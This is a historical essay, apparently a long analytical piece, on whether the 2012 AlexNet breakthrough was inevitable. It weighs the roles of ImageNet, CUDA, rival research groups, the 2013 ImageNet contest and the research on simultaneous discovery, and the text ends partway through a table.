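The training data became available after the computing power did. Li's team presented ImageNet in 2009, and the first ImageNet contest took place in 2010. Before then, a team with enough graphics cards would have had no comparable set of labelled photographs to train on. Given both the hardware and the data, a result like AlexNet's was realistically possible from about 2010, two years before it happened.

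This minimum computing requirement is the well-supported part of the argument. Karpathy's upper limit on progress is the same idea, because if computers allow only so much progress by a given year, a result that needs more computing has to come later. This explains why nobody, however clever, built AlexNet in 1995 on an ordinary research budget.

Showing that the breakthrough was nearly inevitable also requires a date by which somebody would probably have made it. Low prices alone do not establish that date, because it also depends on how many groups are able to try. Suppose that ten groups have the cards, the photographs and the skill, and that each has a 10% chance per year of successfully training a large network on ImageNet. If they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, within a year and 96% within three years. With only two such groups and the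 same card prices, the chances are 19% and 47%.

The groups may not decide independently either. If all ten ignore neural networks because the same respected people told them to, they are hardly more likely than one group to make the breakthrough. Nobody entered a deep learning system in the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011, although the data was free to entrants and a suitable card cost about $500. The breakthrough therefore did not follow immediately once free data and cheap hardware were available. But two years is little time to write the software and find the right settings, so this doesn't prove that the wait could have lasted much longer.

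Sutskever, who persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet, has described what was missing in similar terms. In a passage that Gwern quotes in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he says that the ideas were all there but the field lacked labelled data and computing power. Once people had both, they still needed "conviction" that the combination would work. Sutskever has an obvious interest in this account, because he was one of the few who had that conviction, but it does fit the two contests that had no deep learning entry.

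Gwern relies on the same explanation when he discusses GPT-3, the language model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI announced in May 2020. He writes that the limiting factor is "less hardware than human", since Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had the money and the machines but did not believe that making models larger would work so well. Five months after the announcement, he noted that no other group had built a model larger than Microsoft's 17-billion-weight model, which predated GPT-3. Others matched GPT-3's size in 2021. These groups had the hardware all along, and they also had a working example to copy, which nobody had before AlexNet.

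If capable hardware could go unused in 2020 because too few researchers believed in an approach, the same could have happened in 2012. Falling prices make a very long delay less likely, because each year more people can afford to try an unpopular idea in their spare time. By the mid-2010s, a student could have trained AlexNet in days on a single gaming card. A delay of twenty years is therefore hard to believe, but graphics card prices don't show whether the breakthrough would have come six months later or five years later.

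## The view that the timing depended on a few people and decisions

AlexNet required more than cheap graphics cards. People also had to collect and label a million photographs, make the cards easy to program, and believe that a neural network trained on the photographs would work. Few people wanted to do any of this. If a handful of them had given up, the breakthrough might have come years later, even with graphics cards at the same prices.

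Whether the timing depended on a few people and decisions turns on how easily each could have been replaced. Showing that the work nearly didn't happen at several points is not enough, because someone else might have done it soon afterwards.

### How ImageNet came to exist

Fei-Fei Li became an assistant professor at Princeton in January 2007. As a doctoral student she had made Caltech 101, a set of 9,000 images in 101 categories, and noticed that vision programs did better with larger and more varied training sets. She next wanted to collect pictures of all the common kinds of object. Understanding AI, drawing on Li's memoir, traces this plan to an estimate by the vision scientist Irving Biederman that people recognise about 30,000 kinds of object.

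Li found her categories through a lucky office allocation. Schwarz (2025), in *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind unlocked*, recounts that the linguist Christiane Fellbaum worked next door. Fellbaum had spent 20 years helping to build WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Li took about 22,000 nouns from it, choosing words for things that can appear in a picture.

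Most colleagues saw little point in the project, and a mentor told Li she had taken the idea "way too far". Olga Russakovsky, who later worked on ImageNet as a graduate student, told Schwarz that "prestige comes from building models", so most researchers did not see why collecting data would interest anyone. Li did have one senior ally at Princeton, the computer systems professor Kai Li, whose student Jia Deng became central to the work.

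Li planned to pay undergraduates to check pictures from internet searches, but she and Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Then she heard about Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website launched a couple of years earlier where people do small tasks for small payments. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries labelled the 14 million images in about two years, and three people looked at each one. Li writes that her laboratory spent those years "on the knife-edge of our finances".

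Someone could have built a training set as large as the contest's without Mechanical Turk. The contest's set contained only 1.2 million photographs, about a twelfth of ImageNet. If the 18-year estimate was for roughly 14 million images, the undergraduates could have finished a set of that size in a year and a half. But nobody in 2007 knew that a million photographs would be enough, and hardly anyone wanted that many. The project would still have needed someone who already wanted a dataset more than a hundred times as large as Caltech 101.

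ImageNet then nearly went unnoticed. The computer vision conference CVPR accepted Li's paper in 2009 only as a poster. To attract more interest, she started the contest, which drew 11 teams in 2010 and fewer in 2011. The winning scores improved so little that Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right and ImageNet was too hard for most algorithms, and she held the 2012 contest reluctantly.

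Cancelling the 2012 ImageNet contest would probably not have prevented AlexNet. Krizhevsky could still have used the public data from the 2010 contest to show that his network beat the best published method. But he would have had to convince reviewers, which might have taken longer than winning a contest.

### Nvidia's spending on CUDA

Investors disliked CUDA when Nvidia released it in late 2006. The company was spending heavily on a feature for scientists, who bought far fewer cards than gamers. By the end of 2008 its share price had fallen by 70%, but stock markets everywhere crashed that year, so download figures are better evidence of how CUDA itself was doing. According to Understanding AI, downloads peaked in 2009 and fell for three years, while board members worried that the low share price would attract corporate raiders. Jensen Huang kept the project going anyway.

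If he had stopped in 2009, researchers could have kept using the cards and software they had. But they might not have got the faster cards of 2010, and on older ones training AlexNet once would have taken weeks instead of days. Nvidia's rival AMD also sold fast gaming cards, which researchers could have programmed with OpenCL, a 2008 standard for writing programs that run on different makers' chips. They would have had to rewrite their CNN code, with less help from the manufacturer. A delay of one to three years seems plausible, and it would have affected Lugano as well as Toronto, because both groups programmed in CUDA.

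In 2009 Hinton's group got surprisingly good results in speech recognition with Nvidia cards, and he told an audience of about a thousand machine learning researchers to buy some. He then asked Nvidia for a free card, and the company refused. Nvidia evidently did not expect much from neural networks, but a card cost only about $500, so this well-known refusal hardly endangered AlexNet. The audience matters more for the argument, since any of those researchers could have taken Hinton's advice.

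### How the Toronto group came to try ImageNet

In 2011 Hinton was asking colleagues what would convince them that neural networks were the future. Jitendra Malik, a prominent computer vision researcher and a sceptic, suggested the PASCAL contest, which had 20 categories and about 20,000 images. Hinton thought this was too small, so Malik suggested ImageNet.

Sutskever got there by a different route, which he described to the podcaster Lex Fridman in *Ilya Sutskever*. In 2010 the researcher James Martens trained a ten-layer network from random weights without pre-training. Sutskever connected this with the fact that people recognise an object in about a tenth of a second, during which a neuron can fire only about ten times. He reasoned that a network about ten layers deep should therefore be able to recognise objects too, and that training should find the right weights if there were enough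 labelled images. Martens's result mattered because it suggested that training could find such a network, whereas the brain shows at most that one exists.

Sutskever's remaining doubt was whether anyone had enough computing power. Then Krizhevsky wrote what Sutskever calls "insanely fast" GPU code for CNNs, and Sutskever wanted to try ImageNet at once. Hsu writes that Sutskever talked Krizhevsky into it, and that Krizhevsky trained the network in his bedroom at his parents' house. Hinton says in the University of Toronto's *The neural network that led to a Nobel Prize is preserved* that "Ilya thought we should do it, Alex made it work" and that he himself got the Nobel Prize.

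Malik's advice was probably the easiest part to replace. Sutskever was already looking for a big labelled dataset, and ImageNet was much the biggest.

Krizhevsky's skill was rarer. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) name his very efficient use of multiple GPUs as one of two key factors in the 2012 win, along with the labelled images from Li's team. But the second GPU lowered AlexNet's error only slightly, so a one-GPU version would still have won easily. Cireşan in Lugano and the programmers in Bonn and Innsbruck had also written fast GPU code for CNNs. Any of them might have matched Krizhevsky's program if they'd had a reason to spend a year on ImageNet.

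Sutskever supplied the reason. Others could have made the same argument, but he is harder to replace. The Lugano group also knew by 2010 that deep networks could learn without pre-training, but it did not enter the ImageNet contest. The established vision groups that did enter had built their careers on other methods. *La revanche des neurones* (2018), a French history of the return of neural networks, quotes a witness who remembers Hinton arriving at the 2012 contest as an outsider and causing an earthquake.

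### Reviewers who turned neural networks away

Neural network researchers had trouble publishing. In *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*, Hinton describes three rejections. The neural network conference NIPS rejected one of his papers because it had already accepted one on deep learning and did not want two. In about 2009, a reviewer for the machine learning conference ICML told Bengio that neural network papers had no place there. In the case Hinton considers most outrageous, LeCun and his collaborators sent the computer vision conference CVPR a paper on labelling every part of a scene, with better results than existing methods. One reviewer objected that the paper taught nothing about computer vision because the program had learned everything.

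This is presumably the rejection from around 2012 that the Toronto group also recalled. LeCun's group presented a paper on the same kind of task, *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers*, at ICML in June 2012, so the work may have become public within months of the rejection.

Researchers remember their rejections, so three anecdotes from a winner are not enough to establish how often reviewers treated neural networks unfairly. CVPR also accepted the Lugano group's paper in 2012. But the objection to LeCun's paper still matters, because higher accuracy could not have answered it. The reviewer wanted an explanation of how vision works, which a network that learns its own features does not provide.

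A contest avoids this problem because the organisers score programs by their mistakes, regardless of method. Without ImageNet, a group with a better network would have had fewer ways to prove it was better to people who disliked the method.

### The hardware lottery

Gamers paid for the development of the chips that trained AlexNet. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea often succeeds because it happens to suit the computers and software of its time, even if a rival idea is just as good. She calls the use of graphics chips for neural networks a "hardware fluke".

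Researchers pointed out in the 1980s that neural networks needed hardware that could do many calculations at once, and several teams built special chips for them. The chips were expensive to develop and had no mass market to pay for improved versions, so the projects ended. Hooker blames unsuitable hardware for much of the roughly three-decade delay between the main inventions and their wide acceptance.

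She compares this with Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable computer in 1837 but had difficulty making precise enough parts. Others rediscovered his main ideas a century later. The comparison shows how long an idea can go unused without suitable hardware, but CNNs were never lost as Babbage's ideas were. LeCun and others were still working on them and could use faster chips when they became available.

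Hooker admits that it is hard to work out how an idea would have fared on different hardware, but one of her examples gives some indication. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with four GPUs and two processor cores. The second team needed far less equipment, but Google had already shown that the task could be done without GPUs.

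The Innsbruck group's 2009 machine provides a basis for estimating what it would have cost to train AlexNet on ordinary processors. Its processor had a peak of 90 billion operations a second. If such processors reached 30% of their peak, as the Toronto cards did, about 37 of them would have matched Toronto's trillion operations a second. Dividing one network among 37 computers would have been considerable trouble, but a well-funded laboratory could have afforded the machines, which at €900 each would have cost about €33,000.

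The graphics card in the Innsbruck machine had about 7 to 11 times the processor's peak speed, depending on which operations one counts. If the speed per dollar of ordinary processors had doubled every 20 months, as it did for gaming cards, a student using them would have had to wait five or six years for them to catch up.

Sutskever doubts that the timing was much of a fluke. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that smaller and cheaper transistors led to both the data and the GPUs. They made personal computers affordable, people connected them to the internet, and the internet filled with pictures. Meanwhile, chip makers looked for ways to use the extra transistors and found one in games. He accepts that GPUs might have arrived five or ten years later in a world without gaming, but finds such a world hard to imagine.

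### Which steps had no second candidate

Any event looks fragile if someone tells its history in enough detail. Suppose a result needs ten steps, and the person responsible for each has an 80% chance of succeeding. The chance that all ten of these people succeed is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. But if a second person could also do each step, with the same independent chance of succeeding, each step succeeds 96% of the time, and the chance of getting the result at all rises to 66%. With three people per step, it rises to 92%.

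The number of backups therefore matters more than the number of steps. The delays below are rough judgements:

| If this had been missing | Possible replacement | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fellbaum in the next office | WordNet was already in use elsewhere | None to a few months |
| Malik's suggestion | Sutskever's own search for a large dataset | None to a few months |
| The 2012 contest | The public 2010 data | Months for the result, perhaps longer for its acceptance |
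| Krizhevsky's code | GPU programmers in Lugano, Bonn or Innsbruck | Months to two years |
| Sutskever's confidence | Another neural-network group | Months to a few years |
| Mechanical Turk | Student labellers and a smaller dataset | One to two years |
| CUDA after 2009 | Older Nvidia cards, or AMD cards with OpenCL | One to three years |
| Gaming chips | Many ordinary processors | Little for a rich laboratory, five or six years for a student |
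| Li's decision to build ImageNet | No comparable project under way | Probably several years |

None of the other datasets available could have replaced ImageNet. PASCAL was too small, as Hinton had pointed out to Malik. Tiny Images, which researchers at MIT and New York University published in 2008, had about 80 million pictures and, like ImageNet, took its nouns from WordNet. But the pictures measured only 32 by 32 pixels, and nobody had checked most of the labels. CIFAR-10, a selection from Tiny Images, was properly labelled but small.

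Other teams built large datasets within a few years of ImageNet. In 2014 they released Places, with millions of labelled scenes, and Microsoft's COCO, with more than 300,000 photographs of everyday objects. But by then researchers had seen what AlexNet did with a million photographs, and it is unclear whether anyone would have paid for so much labelling without that example. A company with its own image search engine might have, though perhaps without publishing the data.

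Speech recognition was another way to convince people that deep networks worked. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton recount that in 2009 two of Hinton's students, using Nvidia cards, slightly beat the best earlier results on a standard set of recordings. Similar networks did well on large vocabularies in 2010, and by 2012 Google was using one for voice search on Android phones. None of this depended on ImageNet. If Li had given up on ImageNet, large companies would still have known by 2012 that deep networks worked on a difficult practical problem, and some would probably have tried them on photographs, though they would have had to label the photographs first.

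### What the participants think would have happened

Patel asked Sutskever how much later the deep learning revolution would have come if he, Hinton and a few other pioneers had never been born. Sutskever guessed about a year, and at most "a modest number of years", though he said nobody can rerun the world to check. He argued that as GPUs improved, training a large network would have taken less skill, because people would not have had to optimise their code so carefully. He also said that ImageNet was very hard to handle when it came out, but that a few years later anyone could have downloaded it and experimented with it.

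Sutskever's estimate is modest even though he had every reason to think his own work essential, which makes it more credible. It also fits his view that the project needed conviction, because people need less conviction to try something that takes a weekend than something that takes a year. But he was imagining a world that lacked the Toronto group and still had ImageNet, so his estimate does not cover the loss of Li's dataset, which was the hardest thing to replace.

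In his Turing lecture, Hinton called the increase in computing power the deciding factor and gave much of the credit to people who built fast computers and those, like Li, who collected large databases. Russakovsky told Schwarz, "Without the data, you can't get the results." Li has described AlexNet as the first time that neural networks, big data and GPU computing came together. In these remarks, all three describe what the breakthrough needed, but none estimates how long it would otherwise have taken.

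## Who else was close to the same result between 2011 and 2013

Sutskever's guess of about a year's delay assumes that some other group was nearly ready to do what Toronto did. The most likely candidates were groups in Lugano, New York, Bonn and Stanford, where Andrew Ng's researchers worked with Google. None of them entered a network in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Their papers show fairly well what each group could do, but there is much less evidence of what each planned to do next.

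Speech groups at Google, Microsoft and elsewhere also had deep networks, fast computers and money, but they were working on sound.

### Lugano's absence from ImageNet

Cireşan had been writing GPU code for neural networks since 2008. In a 2014 interview for NVIDIA's *CUDA Spotlight*, he recalls that he was finishing his doctorate in Timişoara, Romania, and running experiments on 20 computers when his adviser bought a GTX 280 the week it came out. After several days of work, one part of his program ran 20 times faster. He had considered using graphics cards for a different vision problem in 2006, but CUDA did not exist yet and he decided the programming would take too long.

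By 2012 his group had fast code, a run of contest wins and experience with almost a million images of Chinese characters. Cireşan told NVIDIA that his network kept improving as he trained it on more of those characters, so the Lugano group had some reason to expect that its networks would also benefit from a very large set of photographs. Other researchers learned much the same thing from AlexNet.

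No one in the group appears to have explained why it stayed out of the ImageNet contest. Cireşan does not mention ImageNet in the 2014 interview, although the interviewer asked about his datasets and results. Schmidhuber does not mention it in The Kurzweil Library's *How bio-inspired deep learning keeps winning competitions* (2012) either, an interview he gave about two months after AlexNet's win, in which he went through eight contests his group had won. He also does not explain on his anniversary page how the group chose its contests.

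Limited computing power may have deterred the group. Cireşan's program trained each network on a single card, and in 2014 he was still only planning to spread one network over several. His training runs took between two hours and four weeks. At the speed the group reached on Chinese characters, training AlexNet on one card could have taken up to five months. But Cireşan estimated that training a typical network took between 1 and 1,000 quadrillion operations, and AlexNet needed about 460 quadrillion. So by 2014 he was used to runs of that size, and in 2012 the group could have started with a smaller network.

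The group's interests probably mattered more. It was developing handwriting recognition for a software company, defect detection for a steel maker and low-power recognition for a car-parts supplier. The contest on dividing cells ended less than three weeks before the ImageNet deadline. When The Kurzweil Library asked about future research, Schmidhuber called the group's current networks "passive learners". He wanted to build networks that move their gaze around an image as people do, and programs that invent their own problems out of curiosity. He did not mention larger networks or datasets.

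The Lugano group did not enter the ImageNet contest in 2013 either. That year it won a second contest on detecting dividing cells, with an F-score 26.5% higher than the runner-up's, and again got the best result on Chinese characters. So a clash of dates probably doesn't fully explain its absence in 2012. It may have stayed out in 2013 partly because entering after Toronto's win would have brought less glory. But nothing suggests that the group was about to train a network on ImageNet, although it probably could have.

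Outsiders also could not easily have reached the same result with the Lugano group's program, because the group did not post the code behind its contest wins. When Schmidhuber answered questions on Reddit some years later, the most popular question was why. According to FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*, he replied that industrial projects tied up some of the code, and he admitted that "we published less code than we could have."

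### New York University

New York University had two groups with complementary experience. LeCun had worked on CNNs since the 1980s, and his student Sermanet had almost beaten Schmidhuber's Lugano team in a traffic sign recognition contest. Schmidhuber told The Kurzweil Library that his team thought it had a comfortable lead in the online stage until the New York team "surged ahead" on the last day. He said Cireşan, Meier and Masci had to work late into the night to regain first place. Rob Fergus, a computer vision researcher at the university, had helped create Tiny Images and already believed that large image collections were useful.

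Fergus and his student Matthew Zeiler were also working on networks that learn several layers of features from images. In 2011 they published the adaptive deconvolutional network, which learned without labels. They later used the same idea to show what each layer of a CNN responds to, which helped them choose better designs.

Once the New York researchers turned to ImageNet, all three of their entries in the 2013 contest had lower error rates than AlexNet. Zeiler and Fergus entered together, LeCun and Fergus entered with Sermanet and others, and Zeiler's new company, Clarifai, won. But both of Zeiler's entries used dropout, with credit to Hinton's group, and Clarifai also cropped random 224 by 224 pixel patches from slightly larger images, as Toronto had done.

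It is unknown whether anyone in New York considered entering in 2012. No statement about it from LeCun, Fergus or Zeiler has turned up, nor has any CNN from New York that was trained on the full ImageNet contest data before AlexNet. In the first half of 2012, LeCun's group was working on labelling every part of a scene. New York had the best combination of people among the four candidates, and evidence of a private plan to enter ImageNet would change the estimate of the delay more than any other single fact.

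### Bonn

In 2009 Uetz and Behnke had already used a graphics card to train a large network on natural photographs, with labels alone. Working with photographs put them closer to AlexNet than the Lugano group, whose successes came mostly from signs, characters and microscope images. Raschka points out that the Lugano group's paper lists Uetz and Behnke among its predecessors. Behnke had been publishing on layered networks for images since 1999, and his group followed its GPU-trained CNN with a comparison of pooling methods in 2010.

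But there is no sign that Behnke's group at Bonn was planning anything on the scale of ImageNet. They had used only a thirtieth as many training photographs as the ImageNet contest supplied, and their CNN had done worse than their network without shared weights, which gave them little reason to build a larger CNN. Behnke worked mainly on robots, and Bonn does not appear among the 2013 ImageNet entrants.

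### Stanford and Google

Ng's group had been training networks on graphics cards since 2009, but it used Google's ordinary processors for its best-known project, the 2012 network that recognised cats. *Recent progress in image recognition*, part of a LibreTexts textbook on neural networks, dates the great breakthroughs to "2011 to 2015" and begins its account with this network, ahead of AlexNet.

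Google and Stanford were the only candidates to have tried a large neural network on ImageNet before Toronto's win. Their network's first guess was correct for 15.8% of images in a test with about 22,000 categories, a relative improvement of about 70% over the best earlier result. Toronto's network later got about a third right on a version with 10,184 categories. Having fewer categories makes the task easier, but probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

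The network learned its features from millions of unlabelled frames of YouTube videos before the researchers trained it further with ImageNet's labels. Its units looked at local patches but did not share weights across the image, so it was not a CNN. The team had the data, the money and an interest in ImageNet, and needed only to share the weights and rely on labels from the start. Dropout and ReLU would also have helped. These were small changes for such good programmers, but the team had no particular reason to make them because the project was meant to find out how much a network could learn without labels. The good result may also have encouraged the team to continue that way.

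### The ImageNet contest of 2013

A year after AlexNet was the only deep learning system in the contest, nearly every team used CNN. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013) lists 18 teams in the classification task, and 16 of them had at least one CNN in their entries. These are some of the best results, with top-5 errors:

| Team | Top-5 error | What it took from Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifai | 11.2% | Dropout |
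| National University of Singapore | 13.0% | Krizhevsky's code |
| Zeiler and Fergus, New York | 13.5% | Dropout |
| Andrew Howard | 13.6% | The 2012 network, with more altered images |
| Sermanet, LeCun, Fergus and others, New York | 14.2% | Not stated |
| Amsterdam | 14.3% | Networks "compatible" with the 2012 winner |
| *Toronto's winning entry of 2012* | *15.3%* | |
| Best entry without a CNN (Singapore) | 22.4% | |

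Clarifai won by 1.8 percentage points. Without extra training data, its error was 11.7%, and one of its networks alone, at 12.5%, would also have beaten Singapore. Eight teams did better than Toronto had in 2012. Switching to CNNs roughly halved Amsterdam's error, which had been 29.6% with the older methods in 2012. Howard was a consultant who entered alone.

The teams' descriptions of their entries suggest that most were following Toronto rather than on the point of making the breakthrough themselves. Twelve of the 16 CNN teams name Toronto's network, its code or its paper on dropout. Adobe's team wrote that its algorithm "is based on the University of Toronto NIPS 2012 paper". A team at Berkeley set out to reproduce AlexNet exactly and publish the program, and got within about a point of AlexNet's result. The Singapore team thanked Krizhevsky for sharing his code. Of the other four teams,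 three used dropout or AlexNet's arrangement of five convolutional and three fully connected layers, and the fourth was LeCun's, which gave few details. No team mentioned Cireşan's networks. A team at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing tried an activation function that Schmidhuber's group had published in 2013, but in a copy of AlexNet.

By the 2013 contest, every team knew that a CNN could win by a wide margin. They could look up the number of layers and the settings in a paper, and download working code. Nobody outside Toronto was in that position in the summer of 2012. We can therefore learn from the 2013 contest how quickly competent people could copy AlexNet, but very little about how soon they would have tried something like it on their own.

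A rival to Toronto also needed to make a good attempt, since even copying AlexNet did not guarantee a good result. Three of the 16 CNN teams had errors between 25.2% and 26.2%, worse than the best entry without a CNN and at best slightly better than second place in 2012. One of them, a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, built on Krizhevsky's code and trained a network with 35 million weights for two days. If a network like that had been the first CNN in the contest, the computer vision researchers who doubted neural networks would have felt confirmed, and others might have been put off trying them.

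The results do help estimate one part of the delay, the time the work takes after a group decides to do it. A year was enough for most teams, at least when they already knew the method. The work also required little equipment. Clarifai trained each of its networks, with 65 million weights, on one graphics card in ten days.

Meanwhile the older methods were improving. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calculates that AlexNet was equivalent to three years of progress at the earlier pace if one subtracts error rates, or six if one uses the reciprocal of the error. This suggests roughly how long the field would have needed to reach the same accuracy without CNNs. But the earlier pace is based on only two contests, and in 2013 the best entry without a CNN had an error rate 3.8 points lower than Tokyo's 2012 entry. If the test photographs were equally hard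 and that faster pace had continued, the older methods would have matched Toronto's 15.3% in about 2015.

The older methods might well have slowed down before that, and some of their improvement may itself have been a response to AlexNet. Oxford, for example, made a deep version of its Fisher vectors by stacking them in two layers, which reached 23.1%. Still, a later CNN would have had to beat better methods. A single AlexNet, at 18.2%, would have won in 2013 by about four points instead of eight. A network built to the Lugano recipe might just have beaten the older methods in 2012, but would probably have lost in 2013.

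### How independent the groups were

How far these groups count as separate chances depends on what they had in common.

They seem to have written their programs separately. Cireşan told NVIDIA that no library for CNNs existed when he began, so he wrote everything directly in CUDA. Krizhevsky and the researchers in Bonn had their own programs. This is good evidence that capable people in several places were taking up graphics cards at the same time. One was a doctoral student in Romania whose adviser had bought a card.

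The groups knew about each other's results. Cireşan and colleagues had put their report online 20 months before AlexNet's win. In August 2011, the Lugano group presented its fast networks at a conference on Google's premises in California. Schmidhuber (2012) announced the group's wins to other researchers by e-mail in March, adding, "No unsupervised pre-training is required." So anyone who produced a network like AlexNet in 2013 or 2014 would probably have known of Lugano's success, which might have been one reason they tried.

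Several people also connected the laboratories. Hsu notes that LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher with Hinton in Toronto in the late 1980s. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, a main author of the Google network, had published on CNNs with LeCun in 2007. Schmidhuber told Reddit users that his former student Alex Graves had gone to Hinton's laboratory and another, Tom Schaul, to LeCun's. LeCun sat on the doctoral committee of Jonathan Masci, who co-wrote the Lugano report.

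The Lugano group was nevertheless the most separate of the leading CNN groups. In a explanation quoted by FastML, Schmidhuber said he was rarely seen with Hinton, LeCun and Bengio because their laboratories were close to each other and shared a Canadian funder, while his were more than 6,000 km away and relied on Swiss, German and European grants. He said he had also largely stopped going to the NIPS conference, where the other three met, because for some years it favoured methods other than neural networks.

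Cireşan and colleagues in Lugano wrote their own program but tested their first CNNs on MNIST, NORB and CIFAR-10, all made by rival groups. LeCun and his collaborators had put together MNIST and NORB, and Krizhevsky and his colleagues in Toronto had made CIFAR-10 from pictures in Tiny Images. All the groups with GPU code used Nvidia cards. Only Google had a serious alternative in its thousands of ordinary processors.

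Without Toronto, most of this sharing would not have lengthened the delay, because the other groups would still have had ImageNet, CUDA and the Lugano papers. But a shared opinion about what was worth trying could have held them all back.

How soon another group could have matched the result also depends on how much of the Toronto group's work one assumes is missing. By July 2012 the group had published both dropout and its code, so if Krizhevsky had stopped work then, another group could have continued from there fairly quickly. If Hinton's group had never existed, its rivals would have lacked dropout, the 2010 ReLU paper and CIFAR-10, and would have had to find substitutes or accept a less accurate network.

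### How long the delay might have been

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on independence. Suppose that each of the four groups would have trained a CNN that clearly beat the older methods on ImageNet at a rate of 0.3 a year. This means that in any month before it succeeds, the group has a chance of about 2.5% of doing so. The chance that at least one of n independent groups succeeds within t years is then

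1 − e^(−0.3 × n × t)

With four groups and one year, the exponent is −1.2 and the chance is 70%. Suppose instead that all four were waiting for the same doubt to go away, for example the doubt that networks could learn natural photographs from labels alone. Then they count as a single group, and the chance falls to 26%. The table adds two other cases, in which the groups are independent but their rates differ:

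| Assumption | Combined rate per year | Within one year | Within two years | Even odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent groups | 1.2 | 70% | 91% | 7 months |
| One shared doubt | 0.3 | 26% | 45% | 28 months |
| New York was already preparing an entry (its rate is 1) | 1.9 | 85% | 98% | 4 months |
| Lugano and Bonn would not have tried (their rates are 0) | 0.6 | 45% | 70% | 14 months |

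The rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured them, and 0.3 makes success by any one group within a year possible but unlikely. The table mainly helps show which facts would change the answer. An e-mail from the spring of 2012 in which LeCun or Fergus discussed the ImageNet contest would move New York towards the third row, as would evidence that Google was planning to train its network on labels alone. Lugano's absence in 2013, its director's other plans and Bonn's lack of visible interest in ImageNet point towards the last row.

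The formula probably overstates the chance of success in the first year, because it includes the possibility that a group succeeds the day after it starts. Krizhevsky needed about a year to get his network right. If none of the other groups had begun by autumn 2012, they would have had little chance of finishing by autumn 2013, except perhaps Google with its huge computing resources. All the dates would then be up to a year later.

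The formula is probably too pessimistic over longer periods, because GPUs were getting faster, companies were seeing deep networks improve speech recognition, and groups outside these four could have joined in. At least 13 teams trained a good CNN in 2013, so lack of skill had not kept most of them from trying earlier.

The groups seem to have held back for different reasons. Lugano, New York and Bonn had all trained networks successfully from labels alone, so they had already rejected the usual objection to that method. Lugano preferred other applications, and New York was labelling scenes. Google and Stanford were very interested in ImageNet but favoured learning from unlabelled data. One group could therefore have changed its mind without the others, which supports treating them as mostly independent. But these reasons also make it less likely that any particular group was about to train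 a network on ImageNet from labels alone. Allowing for that and for the time the work would take, a delay of one to two years without AlexNet seems most likely, somewhat longer than Sutskever guessed. A five-year delay would mean that New York and Google, despite their advantages, did not try this until 2017.

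## What simultaneous discovery shows about inevitability

The estimate of a one- to two-year delay without AlexNet depends on what particular groups could and wanted to do. An older argument for inevitability doesn't need those details. Lugano and Toronto built similar networks 14 months apart, counting from Lugano's traffic-sign final, or 20 months apart, counting from its first report. People who work separately seldom arrive at the same thing at nearly the same time by luck. By this reasoning, the state of knowledge and technology must have made the result likely, and somebody was bound to reach it.

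A discovery that two or more people or groups make independently is called a multiple. Sociologists, historians and patent lawyers have disagreed for about a century over what multiples prove.

### The case for inevitability

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. It includes calculus, by Newton and Leibniz, and natural selection, by Darwin and Wallace. Four people discovered sunspots in 1611, and five arrived at the conservation of energy between 1843 and 1847. Ogburn thought this happened because inventors mostly combine things their culture already has. Once there were boats and steam engines, somebody was very likely to put an engine in a boat. He was less sure about the wheel, which people seem to have invented only once, although many societies had rolling logs and domesticated animals.

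The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", a line quoted in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*. He had assembled 264 multiples, according to Stein, an economist who studies competition in science. In Merton's view, discoveries with a single finder, which he called singletons, are the ones that need a special explanation, and most only look single because everyone else working on the problem stops when the first person publishes.

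Merton pointed out that scientists worry a lot about being first, which would make little sense if nobody else were close. Brooke, in the London Review of Books, counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments. Merton also cited the chemist Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished. Others later made the same discoveries without being able to copy him. His case is better evidence of inevitability than a race between rivals, because publication could not have stopped anyone, but it covers only one man's work.

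In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Stanford law professor Lemley (2011) applied the argument to patents, concluding that two or more teams invented almost every significant technology at about the same time. One of his reasons is that a sudden change in supply sets many people to work at once. If batteries became much cheaper and longer-lasting, for example, several inventors would soon build portable versions of plug-in devices. CUDA and the graphics cards of 2010 similarly changed how much computation neural network researchers could afford.

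Lemley also cites a finding that 90 to 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because patent owners only sue when someone else has made something similar, so inventions with no second inventor hardly ever reach court.

### How often two groups find the same thing

A list of simultaneous discoveries can't show how common they are, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person or group made. The economist Matt Clancy reviewed several attempts to count both kinds in *How common is independent discovery?*

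In 1966 Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Of those who answered, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. But scientists work on many projects, and only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current one. If they were on average halfway through their current projects, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%.

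Structural biology offers better data. Researchers who work out the shape of a protein submit it to the Protein Data Bank, usually in confidence, before they publish. Two teams that finish the same protein therefore both leave a dated record, even if one publishes later. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses these records to study races between teams. Drawing on an earlier version of the study, Clancy reports that 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017 had more than one independent finder.

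For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter took about 190 important inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia list of historic inventions and searched for other people who had tried to make each one. For 105 he found at least a workable description or a serious attempt by somebody else. For 72 he found a second success or near-success.

| What the study covers | What counts as a multiple | Share |
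|---|---|---|
| Scientists in four fields, 1966 | Somebody else publishes the result first | About 2.5% of projects |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Two teams work out closely related structures | 2.9% |
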